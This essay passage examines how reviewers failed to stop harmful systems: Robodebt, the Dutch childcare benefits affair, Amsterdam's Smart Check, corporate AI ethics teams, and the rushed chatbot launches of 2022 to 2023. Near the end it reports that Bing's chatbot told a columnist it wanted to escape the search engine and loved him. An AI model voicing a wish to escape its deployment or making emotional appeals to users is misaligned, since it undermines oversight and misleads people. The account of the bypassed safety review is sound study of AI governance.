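Changing the law would have required a bill that Parliament might not pass, and the scheme was due to start on 1 July 2015. Once Cabinet had approved the proposal, the government counted the expected savings in its budget. From then on, an official who questioned averaging was also questioning a figure that ministers had announced. The Royal Commission found that the savings could not be achieved without averaging, so most of the money would be lost if the legal objection was right.

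This was a form of budget dependence, even though nobody had to threaten a lawyer's salary. The reviewers worked for departments whose ministers had promised the savings, so an unfavourable answer would have lost their superiors money and credibility. The pressure increased as the government extended the scheme to further years of records, and by December 2016 its savings were contributing significantly to the plan for a balanced budget.

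The Robodebt scheme saved less than 9% of what the government had expected and cost more than twice what it saved. *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, from the Australian news agency AAP, gives expected savings of $4.7 billion, estimated actual savings of $406 million and a cost of $971 million. The cost and savings figures agree with a passage of the Royal Commission's report that the minister Bill Shorten read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The passage put the total cost at $971.391 million and the net cost at $565.195 million, which leaves savings of $406.196 million.

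Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives a lower figure for the promised savings, $1.5 billion over five years from the original package of measures. The larger figure probably includes the later extensions. The government had to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people and write off $1.751 billion in debts.

The scheme's legal flaws were only one reason for the shortfall. Officials had overestimated the number of debts and their average size, and the online process worked so poorly that the department had to take on many temporary staff to answer questions. A closer look at the savings forecast in 2015 might have raised doubts even among people with no interest in the legal argument. In the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Holmes recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such forecasts and attach any legal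 advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation.

### A pilot that delayed nothing

In May and June 2015, Human Services tested a manual version of the scheme on 1,000 people and then on 1,600 more. About 60 per cent did not respond to its attempts to contact them, far more than the budget forecast had assumed. The department would average the incomes of those who did not respond. The Royal Commission called the result alarming because it implied that 60 per cent of reviews would end in debts that were probably wrong.

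The scheme started on 1 July regardless. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but in November a colleague reported that the brief was "not progressing to the Secretary". The Royal Commission could not establish whether someone had told her the pilot's results in person or whether her staff had been afraid to bring her bad news.

Employees noticed the problem too. Early in 2016, compliance officer Colleen Taylor told her supervisor, an internal help desk and her directors that the process did not gather enough information to investigate a discrepancy properly. According to the Royal Commission, the minister's briefings included none of this. He heard instead about record numbers of reviews and the resulting savings.

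The fault could hardly have been detected from those numbers. The department raised a debt against anyone who did not answer the letter or could not find old payslips, and it counted that debt towards its savings. Wrongly billing people therefore made its results look better, at least until they complained. Its main public defence had the same problem. In early 2017, the department reported that about 80 per cent of its initial letters had ended in a debt, and critics replied that the other 20 per cent must be errors. Neither side could judge accuracy from this figure, since a letter could lead to a debt just by going unanswered.

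By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many complaints from people who had received such letters. Human Services then paused part of the scheme. From February to August, it did not apply averages to people who had received a letter but had not started or completed a review, and it added a manual check before staff used an average. The Royal Commission accepted that Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he would not consider changing its fundamental features, although he believed Cabinet's decision bound him to carry them out.

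The changes made the scheme easier to use, but averaging continued. By July 2017, Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor. The Royal Commission found that he still did not order a comprehensive review.

### What the Ombudsman was told

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government departments, began investigating the scheme in January 2017. His office had no savings target and had played no part in designing the scheme, so it had the kind of independence that the Columbia board wanted for NASA's engineers. But it relied on the two departments for much of its information.

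At a meeting on 16 January, the officials from Social Services did not mention the 2014 legal advice. They then asked someone who had helped write it for a new opinion, and she wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this opinion was wrong and that a colleague's pressure had influenced it. When the Ombudsman's staff asked for the legal basis of the scheme, the department at first withheld the 2014 advice. It sent both documents on 1 March and said that Human Services had adjusted its plans since 2014, which gave the Ombudsman a reason to disregard the earlier warning. The Royal Commission called this explanation dishonest.

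In April, the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, criticised how Human Services had introduced the system. He said in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of its problems. But he found that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). The department accepted all eight of his recommendations, which concerned usability, transparency and fairness.

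Glenn gave substantial weight to a written assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme complied with the law. His investigation might have ended the scheme, but his report became one of its main defences because both departments cited it, including the assurance, whenever anyone questioned the scheme.

Independence from the departments' budgets did not solve this problem. A check equivalent to the back-checks on Gujarat's factories would have recalculated a few hundred randomly chosen debts from payslips. This would have tested the debts' accuracy without relying on anyone's assurance, though not whether averaging was legal.

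Human Services had meanwhile hired the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme's practical problems. By June 2017, the firm had nearly finished a report on the scheme's deficiencies, but the department never received it. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had stopped its delivery, and inferred that she did so because she thought the report would damage the department's reputation and her own.

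### Legal doubts from 2017 to 2019

Anyone who received a debt notice could appeal to a tribunal. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal decided in one such case that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services neither appealed nor changed its practice. Tribunals did not routinely publish such decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of this one. Terry Carney, a law professor who decided similar cases, set out the objections to averaging in an article published in April 2018.

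His article strengthened the doubts of some officials at Social Services, who obtained an opinion from the law firm Clayton Utz that August. It arrived as a draft, which gave officials a reason to wait. The department paid the firm's invoice but never had the opinion finalised, and debts continued to go out for more than a year. The Royal Commission suggested that, until she left the department, the official who had requested the opinion could not decide what to do with advice her superiors would not welcome.

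Career incentives may also have made it harder to correct earlier mistakes. In 2018, Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell at Human Services and had no part in designing the scheme, asked the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, more than once whether it was lawful. By Leon's account, Musolino said yes. The Royal Commission found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for such confidence, and observed that frank advice would have raised the question of why she had not given it in 2017. This is a plausible explanation for her answer and would apply to many reviewers who have kept quiet once, though documents rarely prove why somebody kept silent.

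In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt notice in the Federal Court. The Ombudsman's office was then preparing a follow-up report with a section on the scheme's legality. Leon asked the Ombudsman to remove the section and wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain", a statement the Royal Commission later found misleading. The Ombudsman removed it. On 27 March, government lawyers advised Leon's department that Masterton had a good chance of winning. A week later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) published the follow-up report, which praised the department's "significant progress".

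The department's lawyers had recommended seeking an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, but preparing the request took five months. His opinion that the scheme's use of averaging was unlawful arrived on 24 September. Stuart Robert, the minister then responsible, learned of it only on 29 October. On 19 November, he announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. The whole scheme closed in June 2020.

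Leon's delays seem to have had several causes, and the Royal Commission found no bad faith in them. It pointed to a culture, predating her time in office, that discouraged officials from passing on bad news. The government had also tried to avoid a ruling in Masterton's case and in a second one. But a court could give the government a binding order, while an internal lawyer or an ombudsman could only advise, and the court cases finally made the department seek the answer it had avoided since 2014.

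### Two inquiries with different questions

The Royal Commission investigated how the scheme had come about and who was responsible. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had to decide whether any of them had engaged in "corrupt conduct" as defined in its Act. The National Anti-Corruption Commission questioned more than 40 witnesses in its inquiry and reported in March 2026.

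| Person and role at the time | Royal Commission, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Acted deliberately to mislead Cabinet in 2015 | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman and concealed legal advice in 2017 | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
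| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Took part in misleading the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Failed to warn executives of the legal risk | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

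The two columns do not necessarily contradict each other. The National Anti-Corruption Commission stated that it was not re-examining the scheme as a whole. It cleared four people of corrupt conduct, but an official can fail badly in her duties without being corrupt in the legal sense, so this does not amount to approval of everything they did. Even for Withnell, the findings differ. The Royal Commission found that he had tried to mislead Cabinet, and the later inquiry found that he had misled officials in the other department.

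The National Anti-Corruption Commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities, and neither inquiry was a criminal trial. There was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, so the Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Some of their statements to investigators could not be used in court. The Commission made no recommendations because the government had already changed the budget process and the way agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

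### A lawyer's memo in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back large sums, often everything they had received in a year. It used a computer model to select some claims for checking. But one of the best-known cases began when officials became suspicious of a childcare agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it.

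In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax authority's benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly towards these families and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow her advice. The government agreed to compensate the families only after an outside committee recommended it in November 2019, and members of parliament did not see the memo until October 2020. In November 2020, Palmen told a parliamentary committee that her superiors had stopped involving her in the case.

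The committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Palmen joined the government in December 2024 as the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

Palmen had examined the case and reached a clear conclusion, so a lack of time or information cannot explain why nothing happened. Her memo went to managers in the organisation she was criticising, and following her advice would have meant paying compensation and admitting fault. The office was also under pressure to show that its work against fraud paid for itself. She could not compel a response, and no rule required her managers to send the memo to someone who could.

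### Why Amsterdam stopped Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government developed Smart Check to select welfare applications for closer review. Unlike Robodebt, it was a machine learning model, trained on the results of past investigations. Staff investigated the applications it flagged, and the system did not decide who received or owed money.

MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The city wanted a model that would prompt fewer needless investigations than its caseworkers did, find more real errors, and treat groups of applicants fairly. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers adjusted the training data, and the bias largely disappeared in tests. A council representing benefit recipients still objected to the whole idea, but the city went ahead with a trial on real applications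 in 2023.

In the trial, the model flagged more applications than the city had expected and was no better than caseworkers at finding errors. It was also biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November, after the city had spent about half a million euros. Caseworkers, who may have had biases of their own, went back to choosing which applications to investigate.

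Groot Wassink had supported Smart Check, so stopping it risked some damage to his reputation. But the test results reached him, and he had the authority to act on them. The money at stake was also small compared with a national budget. In Australia, a pilot had also produced worrying results in 2015, but they apparently never reached the head of the department in writing, and the government had already announced the savings.

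The city also knew that the model was meant to do better than caseworkers, so a trial in which it did no better would count against it, even for people who liked the idea. Human Services measured its scheme by completed reviews and savings, and no result of the pilot could have failed that test. United States agencies later received written rules on when to stop an AI system, but even a rough standard is useful if people agree on it before they see the results.

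Other differences make it hard to say how much these arrangements mattered. After the childcare affair, a Dutch politician who kept using a biased welfare model would have taken a considerable risk. Amsterdam was also ending a trial of a few months, whereas by 2017 stopping Robodebt would have meant that the Australian government had to repay people and explain why it had taken their money. Robodebt would have been easiest to stop in June 2015, when the pilot's results were coming in and the first full round of debts had not yet gone out.

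## Ethics teams inside technology companies from 2018

In 2018, large technology companies were hiring people to look for harm in their own products. Public trust in the industry had fallen, and the Financial Times chose "techlash" as the word to sum up the year. Companies published principles for AI, hired social scientists and engineers to apply them, and released free software for checking whether a model treats different groups of people fairly.

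*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, which broadly agreed with one another but left it unclear how to apply them. The researchers interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen were working on the problem alone, and eleven did so on top of their official jobs. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go into use. A team that begins this way may have goodwill but no formal role in approving launches.

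The teams later became more formal. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews, held in the summer of 2022, with 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. Four of the companies had a formal ethics review team or programme. Reviewers often sat outside the product teams and had no launch targets. The Columbia board had wanted similar independence for NASA's engineers, but it also wanted them to be the only people who could grant a waiver. The reviewers had nothing like that power. Some companies let product teams choose whether to ask for a review. Reviewers who found a fault could not always get it fixed, because that depended on the product team's resources and priorities.

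### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google's Ethical AI team was one of the best known of these groups, and it lost both its leaders within three months. Timnit Gebru, who led it with Margaret Mitchell, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. In November 2020, managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions and wrote that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied in December that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

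Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had given one day's notice for a review that required two weeks. Members of her team replied that Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule.

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

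Both disputes began with a research paper, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a reviewer wants to stop a launch. But they affected how reviewers elsewhere saw their own position. In the most detailed study of these teams, many interviewees cited Gebru, a Black woman, as evidence of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds take in this work.

### Twenty-five people who agreed to talk

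For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded. Most of the 25 worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at companies with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. The 25 included four machine learning specialists without such a role, whom the researchers interviewed to learn how colleagues saw the ethics staff.

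The difficulty of recruiting could have skewed the sample in either direction. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have the strictest confidentiality agreements. The researchers changed everyone's name and did not identify the companies, which protected the interviewees but means nobody can ask the companies for their version. Twenty-five interviews also cannot show how many companies work this way.

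Few of the interviewees described open hostility. Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics-related jobs at several companies, found that nearly everyone said they were happy to help. But Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if that meant getting in the way of a colleague's launch.

### Why reviewers lose to the launch date

In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, senior managers set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Product managers had to meet those dates, and the companies judged staff on launches and a few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users. Reviewers depended on the product manager's budget for things such as engineers' time or money to relabel a faulty dataset. Even a product manager who agreed with a review might have no time to act on it before the launch.

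Reviews also tended to start late, often after engineers had trained a model but before they put it into use. At that stage, a reviewer's suggestion can mean redoing finished work. Gabriel, an ethics specialist with a background in philosophy, thought an early conversation would remove most of the anger that reviewers met, and he wondered why teams came to them so late. Incentives may be part of the reason. An early review takes up time immediately, and if it works, it prevents a later delay, which nobody gets promoted for doing.

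When a late review finds a serious problem, delaying the launch may be the only adequate remedy. The reviewer usually can't order a delay, so she has to persuade someone whose performance rating depends on the launch, or appeal to that person's manager. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it", because the process had no place for such an objection.

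Dave started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to find a fault shortly before or after a launch one day and have to become a whistleblower without protection. He also said that the people who have to tell a team to stop are often too junior to make that decision.

The people Rismani and colleagues interviewed described the same conflict. An ethics analyst said her kind of work "can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". A research scientist expected product teams to reply that a proposed fix was nice but did not match how the company measured the teams' performance. Time was also short, and one research manager had a month to build a dataset for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

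Product teams also have a reasonable case, at least on staffing. Siva, a director whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, said that small teams could not keep auditing every product, and that each product team already had its own standards and launch reviews. But he also said that good management was the reason ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He had never consulted the fairness team, and a manager who doesn't ask for reviews will hear of few problems even if they exist.

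### Metrics and reorganisations

Many technology companies guide their decisions with a "North Star" metric, a single figure that every team tries to raise. A rise in monthly users shows up on a chart within weeks, but fairness has no agreed unit. When ethics staff gave engineers software for comparing a model's performance across groups of people, the engineers sensibly asked what score they needed, 80 per cent or 85. Often, no law or standard specified one.

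Someone once told Dave that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the North Star metrics. Several interviewees were therefore spending time trying to devise such a measure. Ali and colleagues point out that this takes staff away from work that would probably reduce harm even if nobody could measure the effect. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed also argued that a bad measure may be worse than none. Robodebt's savings figures suggest they were right, because the figures rose whenever the department wrongly billed someone.

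Frequent reorganisations further weakened the reviewers, though not necessarily on purpose. Many software companies use Agile management, in which teams break work into small tasks, release often and change direction quickly. Some also apply this approach to their own structure. James, an intern on a team studying the harms of a large platform, had three bosses in three months. He could not find out what earlier staff had tried, so he risked repeating it.

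Product teams find reorganisations stressful too, but reviewers without formal authority have more to lose. Ayesha, another doctoral student, said she had to ration her requests to engineers carefully to stay on good terms with them. Dave would find out who had the most influence in a team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. This knowledge takes months to build up and is of little use once those people have moved. If the company had a launch gate, the reviewer would keep her place in the process even if the product manager changed.

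### How a working review can change nothing

Ali and colleagues use the idea of decoupling to explain how a company can employ sincere, capable ethics staff and still launch much the same products as before. In one form of decoupling, staff don't follow the company's policy. The insurer might promise a fairness review of every new assistant but never carry one out. In the other, staff follow the policy faithfully, but it has little effect on the outcome. The insurer's reviewers might examine and report on every version, but all of them still launch on the Monday.

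Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the second kind, because its results are hard to measure and the demand for it comes largely from outside the company. An outright failure to follow a published policy is also embarrassing if it becomes known, whereas a company can still point to a review that changed nothing. They cite a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

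Six acquaintances are a tiny sample. Some ignored recommendations may also have been poor ones, and interviews with reviewers are a bad way to find out. Decoupling can also happen without a cynical plan. Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", or keeping ethics teams mainly for show, but Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff sometimes succeeded, for instance by finding allies or by presenting a problem as one that the product team shared. A similar fault in another product might go unaddressed because of internal politics or because the people involved were less interested.

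A few interviewees worked at companies where product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development. If the product was classed as a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve it. This arrangement addressed late review and the lack of authority, at least formally, and most of these interviewees liked it. Others warned that a checklist changes little by itself, though it can alert an expert to a product they would otherwise not have heard of.

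Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference where thirteen small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company should change. Several groups wanted people at many levels to have a veto over whether a system should exist at all, which no other consideration could overrule. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, and few of them would have had to answer for a missed launch. Such a veto would put the whole burden of proof on operational leaders, and the workshop did not settle how a company should deal with a reviewer who uses it too often.

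### Avoiding the word "ethics"

Reviewers who can't require changes have to persuade teams to make them, and many choose their words accordingly. Kate told Ali and colleagues that she picked up each team's jargon and very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", which she considered loaded. She offered to help the team make a better product, a goal everyone could support. For example, if a speech recognition system often misunderstands people with a particular accent, she could accurately say that it fails some of its customers.

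The tactic gets reviewers into meetings they might otherwise miss. It presents review as part of the product manager's job and gives engineers a problem they know how to work on. But it works only for harms that also make the product worse for the people whose satisfaction the company measures. The insurer's assistant got high ratings from customers it may have talked out of a valid appeal. A tester who had promised to help with product quality would struggle to explain why such a popular product needed to wait.

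The tactic helps even less when the right decision is not to build the system. Several interviewees gave examples in which the solution was to leave AI out of a feature. A consultant criticised investors for funding products that could do harm without meeting any real need, such as systems that promise better advertising. Improving the quality of these products would not address that objection.

Some reviewers have to argue in terms of money instead. James's team was asked to prove that the platform was causing real-world harm and that the company would lose more by leaving engagement alone than by reducing it. He saw no evidence that strong during his internship. The company's data systems were not designed to produce it, and the team was in effect trying to predict the future. Meanwhile, the platform kept maximising engagement. The Thiokol engineers had faced the same kind of demand for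 proof and had only one night to meet it.

Rakova and colleagues heard milder versions of the argument. Some interviewees told managers that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. Others asked what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. That question can persuade a manager who cares about the company's reputation, but it works best for harms that would make a good story. It would be a weak argument for addressing a harm spread thinly over people whom no journalist is likely to meet, however serious the total harm.

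Rismani and colleagues explored a more technical approach by showing their interviewees two methods from safety engineering, including failure mode and effects analysis. In this method, engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail, score each failure for its severity, its likelihood and the chance of detecting it, and rank the failures by their combined scores. Many interviewees thought such methods would give their work a useful structure, though they had only a few minutes to consider each one. A ranking also looks more familiar to engineers than an ethical objection does. But managers who can see which risks rank worst are still not obliged to act. NASA used this method on the space shuttle, and a manager still waived the constraint on the booster seals six times in a row.

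### What product managers say about themselves

Ethics staff tend to describe the product manager as the person who decides. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers about this in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. They interviewed 25 in the United States about generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. Google funded the work. Respondents reported on their own conduct, so some may have presented it favourably.

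| | Rakova and colleagues | Ali and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 26 people working on responsible AI in 19 organisations | 25 people, most of them in ethics roles | 25 product managers, plus 303 survey respondents |
| How the researchers found them | Contacts and referrals | Direct approaches to more than 150 people, and referrals | A call sent out by a large technology company, referrals and a paid online panel |
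| Who decides, by their account | Senior staff, usually under outside pressure | Product managers and the executives above them | Senior management |

The product managers agreed with the ethics staff about the rewards. Jae said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae also said that stopping people from launching without telling them how to move forward was a disaster for the company. A reviewer who says only that something is wrong leaves the product manager with a missed launch date and no plan for fixing the problem.

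The product managers disagreed about who was in charge. Most saw themselves as following standards that senior managers had set, and at larger companies they often assumed that a specialist team had already dealt with ethics. Peter said he trusted his colleagues to have approved a product because so many teams were involved before it went to market. Together with the interviews by Ali and colleagues, this suggests that the ethics team may be waiting for the product manager to act while the product manager believes the ethics team has already done so.

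In the survey, 77 per cent said that uncertainty about what responsibility meant was a problem for them or their team, and 37 per cent said that a lack of incentives was. Confusion may therefore matter more than the career account suggests, although people admit to confusion more easily than to putting a promotion first.

About 80 per cent of respondents reported at least one responsible practice, and the least expensive practices were the most common. Nearly half said they considered data privacy and took steps to protect it, a quarter audited their AI tools, and 14 per cent did adversarial testing. Clear incentives were associated with audits, bias tests and adversarial testing, which take money and other people's time. The link between incentives and protecting privacy or documenting models and data was too weak to rule out chance.

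The largest figure in the survey is that respondents whose organisation had a policy on generative AI had about fourteen times the odds of reporting adversarial testing. Odds are the number who do something divided by the number who don't, so this doesn't mean that fourteen times as many people reported it. If 5 in 100 respondents without a policy reported such testing, about 42 in 100 with one would, which is between eight and nine times as many.

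Even that would not show that the policy caused the testing, because cautious leaders may account for both, as with the banks' risk officers. Smith and colleagues controlled for firm size and industry but could not control for how cautious the leaders were.

### What 161 studies add up to

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found that in more than 120 of them, from the earliest to the most recent, companies gave this work a lower priority than developing AI. Start-ups had the most trouble because they were short of money and had no dedicated teams. The total counts studies in which the problem came up, so it does not show how many companies have it. It also includes the work of Rakova and colleagues, so it is not independent of the evidence above.

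Companies changed over the period. In the early studies, developers described finding bias by accident or through a chat at the water cooler. From 2023, many described regular tests, specialist jobs and committees. Some companies had made good documentation part of how they rated their staff, which directly addresses the problem of career incentives. Most of this evidence compares different groups of people at different times. Vaast's study, one of the 161, has better evidence because she interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

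A company can add ethics jobs and tools while still giving ethics low priority. It might double its ethics staff, for example, while its product teams grow tenfold. Deng and colleagues also raise the possibility of symbolic compliance. As regulation approaches, a company may set up committees and paperwork to show that it has been diligent without changing what it launches. They found that review boards were still rare and often lacked clear authority or money. Researchers can't tell from these studies how much of the new activity is symbolic, because few have been able to follow a product from review to launch.

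Deng and colleagues heard that regulation was a powerful way to win more support, partly because legal departments already had the attention of senior managers. Customer demand also helped. Appeals to long-term profit were common, but many practitioners thought they led to superficial work that lasted only as long as it suited the business. This fits the limits of Kate's approach, although legal requirements can also produce superficial work.

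The evidence relies heavily on interviews. Only two of the 161 studies are controlled experiments, which is too few to settle what would work better, and neither compares with the experiment on Gujarat's auditors. A company could run a similar experiment by requiring a random half of its product teams to have a review at the design stage, then comparing what the two halves launched. Until one does, the case for early review rests mostly on what reviewers say, and they find it easier to work that way.

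The samples are also mostly Western. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of studies with US participants, about 80 per cent and 38 per cent. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Most examined older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that classify or predict, and few looked closely at generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, where the Preparedness team's role was in dispute in 2026. Those companies work faster than most of the firms in these studies, and from late 2022 they were competing to release chatbots.

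## Safety reviews during the chatbot race, 2022 to 2024

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a company that kept a chatbot in the laboratory gave up only potential revenue. After the release, its managers could see the public adopting a competitor's product and wonder how many of those users would ever come back. Waiting now appeared far more damaging to the business, although the technology's risks had not changed since the month before.

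Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, ChatGPT had probably pushed other companies to launch. The institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, called the competition "a race to the bottom". Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, openly provoked Google. Fortune (2023) reported in February that Microsoft hoped the new version of its Bing search engine would make Google "come out and show that they can dance".

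Google's managers told the staff building Bard to work at "Bard speed". Victor reports in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that a legal review of a new feature could start and finish within a day, and that a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. The pace startled some employees and invigorated others. Google had a reputation for excessive caution, so some of the earlier delay may have been unnecessary. A one-day review may have been careless, or it may have been faster only because files no longer sat in a queue.

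Companies had another reason to launch early besides competition. Some faults appear only in real use, as O'Brien and colleagues accept. The Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," a remark that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* later criticised. Bing provided a test of this idea that same month.

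### Microsoft's Bing tests in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models. Microsoft later said the companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product. They had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance division that April, told The New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed the board. He said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the still unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that the board had not approved the test. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

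Microsoft's explanation changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". In June 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. After the article appeared, Microsoft corrected this, telling The New York Times that some small tests in India had used an early version of GPT-4 without prior review by the board.

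Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written before Microsoft corrected its denial, noted that this was the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the article. The correction supports his main claim but does not confirm the rest of his account, which was partly second-hand and included what the board did once it knew.

The tests in India might have given Microsoft an early warning, since Fortune (2023) found that users there appeared to have complained about the chatbot months before it became notorious in the United States. In February 2023, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Microsoft then restricted its responses, and Business Today (2023) reported that restoring long conversations took months of work. Mehdi could fairly say that a limited release had exposed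 a fault and that Microsoft had acted on it, although Microsoft had gone ahead with that release after a small trial in India had apparently exposed a similar fault.

Business Today, citing a Wall Street Journal report from June 2023, said OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing. OpenAI's motives may have been mixed, because Bing's chatbot competed with ChatGPT. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's money and had limited power to insist.

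The episode also shows why a launch review needs a clear definition of a launch. An engineer can see a trial on a small group of users as part of testing, while a safety board may see those users as the first members of the public exposed to the risk. A small test abroad can therefore miss the review without anyone intending to evade it, unlike a release that is called a "flag flip" to avoid review.

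### The risk review before Bard

Google's dispute took place within its own review process. According to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, a Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal (April 2023), Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. Jen Gennai, who led the company's Responsible Innovation group, told a meeting that engineers still had to reach 100 per cent for child safety. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she thought "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch.

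Engineers at other companies had asked their ethics staff whether they needed 80 per cent or 85. At Google, Gennai, the head of a review group, supplied the figure of 85 per cent. Because Gennai was discussing the threshold while Google was hurrying to catch up, it is hard to know whether 85 per cent was good enough or merely achievable in time. A threshold below 99 per cent may be sensible for a limited trial, and 99 per cent may be out of reach for any chatbot.

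In February 2023, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that the chatbot contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. They complained mostly about its quality, though.

In March, two reviewers in Gennai's group formally recommended blocking Bard's release because they feared it would make false or dangerous statements, according to Business Insider (2023), which relayed a New York Times report. Gennai overruled their evaluation. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”* reported her reply that the decision was not hers alone and that senior leaders from other groups had made it. She told Bloomberg that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks before passing it to those leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

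An unnamed former employee later gave a less favourable account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, alleging that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses and sent the product to senior leaders despite their warnings. In both accounts she changed the document, but they differ on whether her changes strengthened or weakened the warning. Outsiders could settle this only by comparing the two versions of the document.

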